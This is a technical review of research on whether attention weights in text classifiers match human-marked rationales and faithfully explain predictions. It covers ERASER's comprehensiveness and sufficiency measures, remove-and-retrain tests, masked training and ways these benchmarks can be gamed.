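Attention trained without marked words does much better than chance on the reviews. People marked roughly 9% of the text, so highlighting the same number of random words would give an F1 of about 9, and highlighting every word would give about 17. As usual, the researchers used human markings to set the number of highlighted words, in this case those in the development data.

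Training the attention directly on marked words raises the score by 15.4 points, and using them in the best joint model that doesn't need the true label raises it by 18.6 points. Classification accuracy on movie reviews barely differed, at 93.1% for the plain classifier and between 93.1% and 93.3% for the joint models.

The version that tags from attention weights scores within 0.5 points of the one that tags from BERT's full vectors on both tasks. For each token, it receives only the weights that [CLS] assigns to that token in the last layer's heads, about a dozen numbers instead of 768. A few attention weights can evidently contain most of the information a tagger needs. But training on marked words also changes BERT, so the result doesn't show that the weights contained this information before that training.

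On propaganda, the tagger gains 3.5 points when it is given the true labels. Labels predicted by the classifier don't help, because its F1 there is about 65 and its mistakes cancel the benefit.

#### The first hundred examples

On movie reviews with fewer than 100 marked examples, training the attention directly worked best, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute to the method adding no new parameters to learn. With more than 100, the joint model did better than direct attention training and significantly better than the best method that used no marked words. On propaganda, the joint model did best at every number of marked examples.

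Marking a hundred reviews at the pace and pay of ERASER's fuller annotations would take a little over eight hours and cost about $71. Developers who want highlights that people agree with therefore have a strong reason not to rely on document labels alone. This argument is weaker when a doctor has to mark each text.

#### When the markings train a selector

ERASER makes a similar comparison for Lei and colleagues' selector and classifier, trained with and without human rationale labels. On e-SNLI, the labels raised token F1 from .379 to .692. On movie reviews, they lowered token F1 from .322 to .285 but raised span F1 from .012 to .124.

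The drop may occur because the training markings are sparser than the test markings, so a model that learns to highlight little misses much of what is marked in the test set. The model's longer, better-placed passages still match more of the marked spans. On FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, the version without marked words scored zero on both measures. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E to unstable training.

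### Hateful and toxic posts

Social media posts are short, and the evidence is often a single insult, so document labels might be more useful for learning rationales there than they are on reviews. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT's attention on marked words from HateXplain, a set of 20,148 English posts labelled as normal, offensive or hateful.

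They chose one head in layer 8 and took the attention weights that [CLS] assigns to the tokens, scaled to sum to one. An extra loss measures the squared difference between each weight and its target, which is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other. Because the weights sum to one, the loss is lowest when the marked tokens share the weight equally, so three marked tokens would ideally get a third each. Results were similar for all heads in layers 6 to 11.

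The table compares the result with earlier models on the same dataset. BiRNN is a recurrent network with an attention layer and no pretrained encoder.

| Attention from | Trained on marked words? | Span F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | No | .167 | .369 | .643 |
| BiRNN | Yes | .222 | .506 | .841 |
| BERT | No | .130 | .497 | .778 |
| BERT, earlier method | Yes | .120 | .411 | .626 |
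| BERT, one trained head | Yes | .539 | .651 | .753 |

Span F1 is more than four times that of BERT's untrained attention, but AUPRC is slightly lower. The new training therefore didn't improve the ranking of words, but it probably made it easier to select whole phrases with a cut-off. If ordinary attention gives one insult most of the weight, a cut-off separates it from the rest of the phrase, while equal weights keep the phrase together. The figures for the other models come from earlier work, and any difference in how the two groups chose their cut-offs would affect F1 but not AUPRC.

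The earlier attempt to train BERT's attention on marked words made all three measures worse, so this training doesn't always help. The BiRNN improved on all three, and its AUPRC is the highest in the table. This is consistent with attention over a simpler encoder being easier to tie to particular words, though the comparison doesn't prove it. Eilertsen and colleagues give no result for random scores, so it is hard to judge how good an AUPRC of .778 is for short posts.

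#### Moving to a different platform

A model trained on marked words also learns the habits of the particular annotators who marked them. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* by Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) tests models on text from a different source. They used HateXplain and the comments from the toxic-word competition that Salemi and colleagues entered, and trained BERT in two ways. One version learned from marked words. The other learned only whether a post was toxic, and they then scored each post's words with gradient methods or LIME, but didn't test attention.

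The table gives F1 for toxic posts, assuming the program already has their toxicity labels. Each column shows the best method of its kind.

| Training data → test data | Document labels only | Marked words | Ready-made word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition → competition | 57.6 | 64.4 | 46.1 |
| HateXplain → HateXplain | 54.0 | 74.9 | 47.4 |
| Competition → HateXplain | 39.0 | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| HateXplain → competition | 35.0 | 27.5 | 46.1 |

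Training on marked words raises scores by 6.8 and 20.9 points when models are tested on the dataset they were trained on. When models are trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it raises the score by 3.8 points in one direction and lowers it by 7.5 in the other, and a ready-made list of toxic words outperforms models trained with or without marked words. Annotators for the competition were told to extract the toxic words, while those for HateXplain were told to highlight whatever could justify the label. Schouten and colleagues found that models trained on marked words tended to include the target of an insult as well as the insult.

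The gap between the two kinds of training therefore comes partly from how much each exposes the model to the annotators' conventions. The document-label method also had some exposure, because the researchers tuned its cut-off on marked posts from the same source as its training data.

#### A narrower gap in Urdu

*MUTEX*, by Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026), reports that a multilingual encoder with a CRF, trained on marked words, reaches a token F1 of 60.0% on Urdu text. A baseline called "attention-based rationale extraction", which uses only labels for whole texts, comes surprisingly close at 53.8%.

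The baseline is Lei and colleagues' selector and classifier again, and despite its name, it doesn't use attention weights as scores. A separate row, "attention analysis", scores 52.7% and appears to use the attention weights of the encoder's last layer.

Both Urdu scores, 52.7% and 53.8%, may be unreliable. The paper's rule selects tokens with an average attention above 0.3. Average attention sums to one over a text, so at most three tokens can pass, yet the average toxic passage has 7.5 tokens. Finding three of 7.5 tokens with perfect precision gives an F1 of only about 57%, so 52.7% would be remarkably high if that row used this rule. The 53.8% also appears in another table, as the score of the supervised model without text clean-up. This could be a coincidence, but until someone repeats the experiments, the Urdu results are weak evidence that document labels are nearly enough.

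### Optimising a mask for each text

Another way to get plausible rationales without marked words is to use more computation on each explanation. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) take an ordinary BERT classifier trained on document labels and search for a good highlight in each review separately.

Their method, MaRC, fades words out much as their rationalized transformer predictor does in training, but it adjusts the word scores separately for each text, over hundreds of steps. The highlighted words should form short, connected passages that are enough to predict the label, without leaving enough information in the other words to predict it.

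Here are the results on the fuller movie markings.

| Method | Token F1 | MAP | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | .473 | .469 | .163 |
| Removing passages in turn | .432 | .448 | .125 |
| Shapley values | .428 | .439 | .079 |
| Gradients, best version | .436 | .396 | .084 |
| LIME | .436 | .380 | .076 |

The gradient row takes the best figure for each measure from the two plain gradient methods and their variants. MaRC leads on all three measures, but token F1 is almost useless here. People marked 31.4% of the words in these reviews, so highlighting every word would give an F1 of about .48, slightly more than MaRC. MAP is more informative because random scores would get about .31. Span F1 is also more informative, and MaRC has its largest lead there.

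Removing MaRC's goal of smooth passages cut span F1 from .163 to .091. Much of its advantage therefore comes from marking connected phrases, as people do. Brinner and Zarrieß didn't include attention in the comparison. MaRC takes two to three minutes per review, while attention weights are available as soon as the classifier has run.

### Asking a language model for the words

A chatbot can also list the words that support a label when prompted. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared these prompted rationales with attention and gradients from the same models. The comparison used 300 test examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER, plus 100 short biographies labelled with the person's medical occupation.

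The researchers gave each model the correct label and the number of words the annotators had marked. They also used attention and gradient scores to select the same number of words. They then fine-tuned the open models on each task and repeated the test. The arrows in the table show token F1 before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and method | e-SNLI | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
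| Mistral-7B, attention | 36.3 → 42.1 | 37.2 → 38.6 | 37.4 → 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B, gradients | 46.5 → 49.7 | 38.0 → 40.4 | 40.8 → 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B, prompt | 40.1 → 35.3 | 26.2 → 26.5 | 44.1 → 45.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, attention | 28.7 → 28.6 | 33.9 → 34.8 | 26.5 → 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradients | 41.4 → 44.6 | 34.3 → 35.6 | 39.7 → 41.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompt | 43.1 → 30.0 | 28.8 → 32.6 | 60.0 → 59.8 |
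| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attention and gradients, taken together, match human annotations more often than prompting does, especially after fine-tuning. Most of this advantage comes from gradients. Llama-3's attention matches the annotations barely better than random words do on e-SNLI and FEVER, and its prompted answers match them about twice as well as its attention does on the biographies.

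Fine-tuning made gradient and attention rationales match human annotations better, and did so more reliably than it did for prompted rationales. Before fine-tuning, the open models classified e-SNLI and FEVER examples little better than chance, so their attention couldn't reflect good decisions. Learning to classify didn't make the models list better words when prompted, and Llama-3's lists for e-SNLI became much worse.

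The prompted answers from both open models score lower than random words on FEVER. One reason may be that the annotators marked small words, such as "on", that a model asked for important words would leave out. For a claim that the Lincoln–Douglas debates took place in Alton, the annotators marked "Alton, on, October, 15". Llama-3 chose "Alton", "October", "Illinois" and "Debates", which many readers would find just as reasonable.

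These models date from 2023 and 2024. Later ones, such as the Gemini models tested on Chinese toxic posts and hospital records, matched human annotations far more closely than attention did. A strong language model is now the better choice for a developer who only wants the words people would mark and can accept the running time. However, the words it lists may have no connection to the classifier that made the prediction.

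## Testing faithfulness by removing words

If a classifier relied on a word, deleting that word should change its prediction. Researchers can therefore test faithfulness without human markings by deleting the rationale, running the classifier again, and measuring how far the probability of its original prediction falls. They can also delete everything except the rationale and check whether the prediction stays the same.

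### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues based ERASER's two faithfulness measures on these experiments. Both use the probability p of the label that the classifier predicted from the full text:

> Comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)
>
> Sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "The plot is dull and the jokes are painfully unfunny". If deleting "dull" lowers this to 0.70, the comprehensiveness of "dull" is 0.25. If "dull" alone gets 0.90, its sufficiency is 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Here "dull" is nearly enough for the prediction, but "painfully unfunny" also supports the label.

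Both measures can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident without the rationale, which is a bad sign. Negative sufficiency means it was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text.

Attention scores each token but doesn't determine how long the rationale should be, so ERASER tries several lengths. It deletes the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. Here is an example for a prediction that starts at 0.90.

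| Tokens deleted | Probability | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Top 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top 10% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Top 20% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Top 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The falls add up to 1.12. ERASER's formula counts the first row as a sixth term, so the averaged comprehensiveness is 1.12 / 6 = 0.187. A program that averaged only the five deletions would report 0.224 for the same classifier and scores. The extra term also caps the result at 0.75, even if deleting 1% of the tokens cut the probability to zero.

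The same percentage removes very different numbers of tokens from long and short texts. The average movie review has 774 tokens, so the top 1% is about eight tokens. The average e-SNLI example has 16 tokens, so even the top 5% is less than one token, and the result depends mostly on the three larger deletions and on how the program rounds.

### Attention on ERASER

These are the averaged comprehensiveness scores for the ERASER baseline. Higher is better.

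| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | .129 | .142 | .187 | .058 |
| FEVER | .037 | .059 | .212 | .034 |
| MultiRC | .036 | .077 | .213 | .029 |
| CoS-E | .080 | .124 | .223 | .072 |
| e-SNLI | .105 | .180 | .437 | .081 |
| Evidence Inference | −.002 | .046 | .006 | −.001 |
| BoolQ | .010 | .024 | .028 | .000 |

Attention clearly beats random scores on movie reviews, but only barely on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E. It trails gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, including movie reviews, where it had matched human markings best. The last two rows are weak evidence about any method, because those classifiers had hardly learned their tasks.

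Attention does somewhat better on sufficiency, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | .097 | .112 | .093 | .330 |
| FEVER | .122 | .136 | .014 | .122 |
| MultiRC | .052 | .064 | −.079 | .081 |
| CoS-E | .217 | .226 | .143 | .224 |
| e-SNLI | .583 | .472 | .389 | .487 |
| Evidence Inference | −.023 | −.138 | −.128 | −.026 |
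| BoolQ | .022 | .031 | −.154 | .005 |

On movie reviews, the words that attention ranks highest preserve the prediction almost as well as LIME's and far better than random words. On FEVER they do no better than random words, and on e-SNLI they do worse (.583 against .487). The nature of the e-SNLI task may partly explain this result, because a contradiction between "indoors" and "outdoors" disappears if only one word remains, so a method that puts most of its weight on one side of the comparison will do badly.

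LIME has an advantage in these tests, as AT2 did in its own, because both learn from what happens when words are removed. Attention is also at a disadvantage because its weights have no sign, so a high-weight phrase may count against the label. Deleting such a phrase can make the classifier more confident, which lowers the comprehensiveness score.

#### Comparing different classifiers

Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable, because a probability that starts at 0.99 can fall further than one that starts at 0.60. Some classifiers' predictions also change a lot no matter which words are removed.

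Suppose attention has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 on one classifier and 0.15 on another, while random scores get 0.28 on the first and 0.02 on the second. Attention is much more informative about the second classifier, despite its lower comprehensiveness there, because it beats random scores by 0.13 instead of 0.02. DeYoung and colleagues included random scores as a reference point for this reason.

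### When the shortened text is unlike the training data

Deleting "dull" and "painfully unfunny" from the example leaves "The plot is and the jokes are". The classifier never trained on sentences like this, so a drop in its confidence may come from the missing evidence or from the broken English.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given classifier, removing words clearly caused the fall. But people expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its training data, and on inputs unlike that data, its output also depends on chance factors such as the random numbers that training started from.

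Their example is a BERT classifier trained to predict the sentiment of single words. To test how important a word is, a program replaces it with BERT's mask token and subtracts the classifier's output for the mask from its output for the word. The classifier never saw a mask on its own during this training, so its output for the mask reflects its earlier pretraining and chance, and both affect every importance score.

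#### Ways of removing a word

ERASER deletes tokens, which is one of several ways to remove words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by removing random words from a dataset of sentence pairs and a dataset of movie review sentences, then measuring how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost. They took a smaller loss as a sign that the altered text was closer to the classifier's training data.

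The two best ways to remove words were replacing them with the mask token and blocking all attention to them. The better of the two beat the third-best method by 1.6 to 5.5 points of accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. On review sentences, replacing a word's vector with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did. Averaging predictions over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

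A better way of removing words reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The other remedies change what the classifier sees in training.

#### Retraining after each removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed training a new classifier after each removal, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and developed it for images. For text, it works like this:

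1. Train a classifier and score the words in every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in the training and test texts.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with masking random words.

The new classifiers were trained on masked texts, so masks are no longer unfamiliar input. If masking the words selected by the scores lowers accuracy more than masking random words does, the selected words must have been useful.

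However, the procedure can miss a faithful explanation when several words in a text support the same label. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the first classifier might rely only on "great". Once that word is masked, the new classifier can learn from "liked" and do just as well, so the original score for "great" wrongly appears uninformative.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) fixed this by recomputing the scores after every round. Once "great" is masked, the new classifier relies on "liked", so a faithful method ranks "liked" highly and the program masks it next. The paper calls this version Recursive ROAR.

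The score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for masking high-scoring words, as a share of the largest possible area. Suppose accuracy averages 80% over all rounds of random masking and 70% when the program masks high-scoring words, and is 50% when it masks everything. The score is then (80 − 70) / (80 − 50), or 33%. A score of zero means that masking high-scoring words lowers average accuracy no more than random masking does.

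The table gives the scores for a bidirectional LSTM with pooling attention. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between an empty input and the real one. The bAbI tasks are artificial reading puzzles.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
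| IMDB reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention has the highest score on five of the eight datasets, though some of these leads are within the margin of error. It scores above plain gradients on all eight, whereas gradients had scored higher than attention for comprehensiveness on all seven ERASER datasets. The two studies differ in their tests, datasets and classifiers, so it's hard to say what caused the reversal.

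Madsen and colleagues' favourable result for attention came from an LSTM with no pretrained encoder beneath it. They also tested RoBERTa, but left out its attention because there is no agreed way to reduce its heads and layers to one score per word. Their result therefore doesn't carry over to classifiers built on BERT.

Retraining has drawbacks too. Each method needs 45 training runs per dataset, five at each of nine masking levels. The result also applies to a type of classifier, not the particular one a company has deployed.

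The masks can also reveal the answer. If a program masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, the new classifier can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. This raises accuracy and makes a good method look worse than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that this error can't make a method look better than it is.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered importance maps for images without using the classifier or its data. Such changes can't add information about the classifier, but they often improved the ROAR score. Song and colleagues attribute this to a bias in favour of blurry maps. They didn't test text, where the equivalent would be spreading a word's score to its neighbours.

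#### Training with masked inputs

Including masked texts when first training the classifier is a remedy that takes less compute. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets. It also made the classifiers much less sensitive to missing words, reducing the resulting loss of accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and almost erased the differences between the ways of removing words.

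It also changed the explanation scores. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 percentage points on BoolQ and from 33.9 to 22.1 on FEVER. Hase and colleagues take such drops as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the original scores. But the scores may also have dropped because a classifier trained on heavily masked texts learns to use whatever evidence remains, so removing a few important words actually affects its predictions less.

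Hase and colleagues didn't test attention weights. Their most worrying result came from a method that tries random sets of words on the classifier and keeps the best-scoring set. With the same computing budget, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On sentence pairs, it found sets of words that made an ordinary classifier slightly more confident than the full text did. When the classifier had been trained with masked inputs, the best sets left it 15 points less confident than the full text did.

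Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, used a wider range of masking rates. They left half of each training batch intact and masked between 0% and 100% of each text in the other half. Training RoBERTa this way took up to about twice as many passes through the data, but its accuracy on complete texts didn't fall on any of 16 datasets.

They also checked whether masked texts were unusual inputs for the classifier by comparing its internal vectors for them with its vectors for known examples. Masked texts often failed this check after ordinary training but almost always passed after masked training. When every word was masked, the classifier with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common label.

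Madsen and colleagues then tested nine ways of scoring words. They masked the top-scoring words, recomputed the scores and repeated, as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. Attention was not among the nine, but the results show how much it can matter whether scores are signed. A signed score separates words that support the label from words that count against it, while an unsigned score gives only the size of the effect. The table shows the results for SST-2, a set of movie review sentences.

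| Method | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | 171.3 | 54.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 |
| Input × gradient | −12.2 | 23.5 |

A score above 100% is possible because the program masks the words that support the label first. The remaining words can push the classifier to the opposite label, making it less accurate than it would be with no words. An unsigned score doesn't separate words that support the label from words that oppose it, so it can't lower accuracy as effectively. Attention weights are also unsigned, so they would have the same disadvantage. The sign helps only if it is reliable, as the result for input × gradient shows.

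However, a developer has to train the classifier this way from the start, so the method can't test a normally trained classifier that is already in use.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer could easily exploit ERASER's measures. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The exploit works because a complete review, a rationale alone and a review without its rationale look quite different.

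They trained a second BERT to recognise which of these three it was reading, and to tell which label the rationale belonged to. The combined system then followed simple rules:

- For a complete text, use the original classifier's prediction.
- For a rationale alone, give its label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, give that label a probability of 0.

Users only submit complete texts, so they would see the same predictions and highlights as before. The table shows how the scores on movie reviews changed when the rationale was the top 10% of tokens. Lower sufficiency scores are better, following ERASER's convention.

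| Word scores | Comprehensiveness: before | After | Sufficiency: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .18 | .89 | .11 | .09 |
| Integrated gradients | .26 | .83 | .08 | .09 |
| LIME | .38 | .82 | .01 | .00 |
| Random | .01 | .65 | .06 | −.12 |

With the trick, random highlights have a comprehensiveness of .65, well above LIME's .38 without it. Sufficiency changed less because it had less room to improve. The original classifier was already about 86% confident, on average, when given only the rationale.

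The trick works by changing the classifier, so it doesn't undermine a comparison of several methods on one ordinary classifier. In the "before" columns, attention still beats random scores on comprehensiveness and trails the other two methods, as it does on ERASER. But the trick is a serious problem for a leaderboard where each team submits its own classifier, because a high score there may have nothing to do with the explanations.

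Using a separate classifier as the judge doesn't remove the problem either. EVAL-X trains a judge on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the correct label from the rationale. Hsia and colleagues got a high score on this test by using word counts, without looking at how their classifier had reached its predictions. For a review classified as positive, they highlighted the words most typical of positive reviews in the training data. With 100 highlighted tokens, the judge's accuracy was 92.4%, almost the same as the classifier's own 92.5%.

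### Reviews from another source

A classifier often has to handle texts from a different source than its training data, where one would expect both its predictions and its explanations to get worse. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on each of six sets of reviews and tested it on that set and two others.

They adjusted ERASER's measures for how the classifier behaves on an empty input, and reversed sufficiency so that higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a prediction has a probability of 0.90 with the full text and 0.50 with an empty input, a difference of 0.40. If deleting the rationale lowers the probability to 0.70, comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.50. If the rationale alone gives a probability of 0.80, it recovers 0.30 of the 0.40, so sufficiency is 0.75.

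The scores often went up on unfamiliar reviews, but so did the scores for random words. The table shows comprehensiveness for two of the six classifiers. In the last column, each attention weight is multiplied by its gradient.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Attention | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | .16 | .31 | .48 |
| IMDB | SST | .27 | .32 | .46 |
| IMDB | Yelp | .21 | .32 | .45 |
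| Musical instruments | Musical instruments | .26 | .26 | .52 |
| Musical instruments | Digital music | .23 | .20 | .46 |
| Musical instruments | Pantry goods | .27 | .22 | .51 |

For the IMDB classifier, attention seems slightly more faithful on SST than on IMDB (.32 against .31), but its lead over random words is .05 on SST, down from .15 on IMDB. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar texts only if it beats random scores, and judging it by the size of its lead.

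Attention usually does better than random on both measures. Its comprehensiveness was higher in 15 of the 18 combinations of training and test data, equal in one and lower in two. Its sufficiency was higher in 14, equal in three and lower in one. Attention multiplied by its gradient did much better, ranking first among all the methods on both measures in all 18 combinations. This fits what Edin and colleagues found on hospital records, where a similar combination agreed better with human markings than attention alone. Unlike the weight itself, the gradient shows how changing that weight would affect the prediction.

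### What sufficiency shows about human rationales

Researchers also use sufficiency to judge human markings. If a classifier can predict the label from the marked words alone, those words seem informative, and training on them should help. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this with four small language models and six datasets, some in several versions, for a total of 14 tasks. They trained attention with an extra loss that pushes the last layer's weights towards the marked words, but didn't compare attention with other explanations.

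This training raised the average F1 on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT improved most consistently. Its F1 for recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics missing from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

Sufficiency did not reliably predict which datasets would benefit from the training. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency tended to gain more, but with so few datasets the correlation could easily be due to chance (−0.49, p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency also had no clear relation to how well a model could learn to identify the marked words.

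Looking at individual texts, Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth with the highest sufficiency values, where the marked words alone worked worst, with the tenth that had the lowest. On the task where attention training had helped BERT most, the trained model was unexpectedly right more often on the first group, by 62 percentage points. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. The researchers conclude that the measure captures the effect of the surrounding words more than the value of the marked ones, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

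Part of this pattern probably follows from how the value is calculated. The paper's version uses the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. A text can have a value of 0.8 only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 when it reads the full text, so its prediction is right. A value of −0.8 requires a probability of 0.2 or less, so with two labels the prediction is wrong. High values would therefore accompany correct predictions even if the marked words were equally informative in every text.

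Their results again show that scores from different models aren't comparable. On the same human markings, overall sufficiency was positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

For models that generate text, some researchers set each word's vector to zero at random, with a probability that depends on the word's score, instead of deleting the top words. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept in the sufficiency test and an 80% chance of being zeroed in the comprehensiveness test. Both tests measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift, compared with the shift when every vector is zero. Higher results are better on both tests.

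*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in this procedure. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so it looks more sufficient. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and attention kept 17, so random scores got .132 on sufficiency while attention got only .052.

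Huang and Chan solved this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a set target. For example, four words with scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 have an average of 0.325. If the target is to keep half of the words, a power of ½ turns the scores into 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The words' ranking by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and took the area under the resulting curve.

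They compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two datasets of generated text. For attention, they used the last layer's weights. With the amount of text held equal, attention clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, by .493 to .427 on one model, where it ranked sixth, and by .461 to .365 on the other, where it ranked fourth.

On comprehensiveness, attention did about as well as random scores on both models (.768 against .779, and .507 against .499). Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, came first on both. But the first model's averages depend heavily on BoolQ, where scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while nearly all the other scores are below 0.85. Without BoolQ, attention averages .567 against .502 for random scores and moves from seventh place to second, just ahead of Grad-ELLM at .550. Huang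 and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM some advantage by choosing, for each dataset, the number of layers that scored best.

Attention did better still on Llama-3.1-70B. It ranked first of eight methods on sufficiency, with .619 against .510 for random scores, and a close second to Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness (.416 to .420). Huang and Chan also deleted whole words in order of their scores and counted how often the predicted label changed. On this test, attention had the best average of all the methods on Mistral and was close behind the leaders on Llama-3.1-8B. Attention needs about 0.3 seconds per review, compared with 45 seconds for a method that zeroes one word at a time.

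These results are noticeably more favorable to attention than ERASER's, though the models, tasks and tests all differ. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was more than about half of the text, so none of them seems good at picking out the few decisive words.

Removing a word from a transformer's input takes away the word's content and also changes the attention weights the model computes for the remaining words. Huang and Chan separated these effects by storing the weights from the complete text and reusing them after the removal. Attention still beat random scores on sufficiency, but several gradient-based methods now beat attention on both models. Huang and Chan conclude that some words with high attention weights have little effect on the output.

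## What attention over mixed representations can and cannot show

A pooling attention weight applies to the vector at a word's position, and that vector already contains information about other words. A program that highlights the word with the highest weight may therefore highlight a word that contributed little to the prediction.

Suppose a review consists of the words "painfully unfunny", and the encoder makes each position's vector from a mixture of both.

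| Position | Attention weight | Share from "painfully" | Share from "unfunny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| painfully | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| unfunny | 0.1 | 20% | 80% |

The pooled vector then contains these shares of the two words:

> "painfully": 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%
>
> "unfunny": 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71%

The program would highlight "painfully", although 71% of the pooled vector comes from "unfunny". Moving all the attention weight from the first position to the second would only reduce the share of "painfully" from 30% to 20%, so very different weights could lead to almost the same prediction.

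Real encoders are non-linear, so nobody can divide their vectors into exact percentages, and the example only illustrates the problem. In 2019, researchers disputed how much the problem matters in practice.

### Comparing attention with gradients and word removal

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) starts from two properties one might expect of attention weights that explain a prediction. The weights should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. Most of the paper's experiments use attention over a bidirectional LSTM.

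To test the first property, they compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output after removing each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.37 means the two rankings order about 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

The last column of the table shows results for a simpler network that processes each word separately, so its vectors contain no information about other words. For tasks with two labels, the figures cover one label, and the other gave similar results.

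| Dataset | LSTM: gradients | LSTM: word removal | Separate words: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Attention agrees with gradients much better when the encoder doesn't mix words, as one would expect if mixing causes much of the disagreement.

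A low tau could also come from noise. Most words in a review hardly matter, so their ranking is arbitrary, and they make up most of the pairs that tau compares. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, although the same noise affects them. They don't treat either measure as the true importance of each word. The test shows that an LSTM's attention ranks words differently from two other reasonable measures, but it doesn't show whether attention and those measures agree on the few most important words.

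### Changing the weights

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01.

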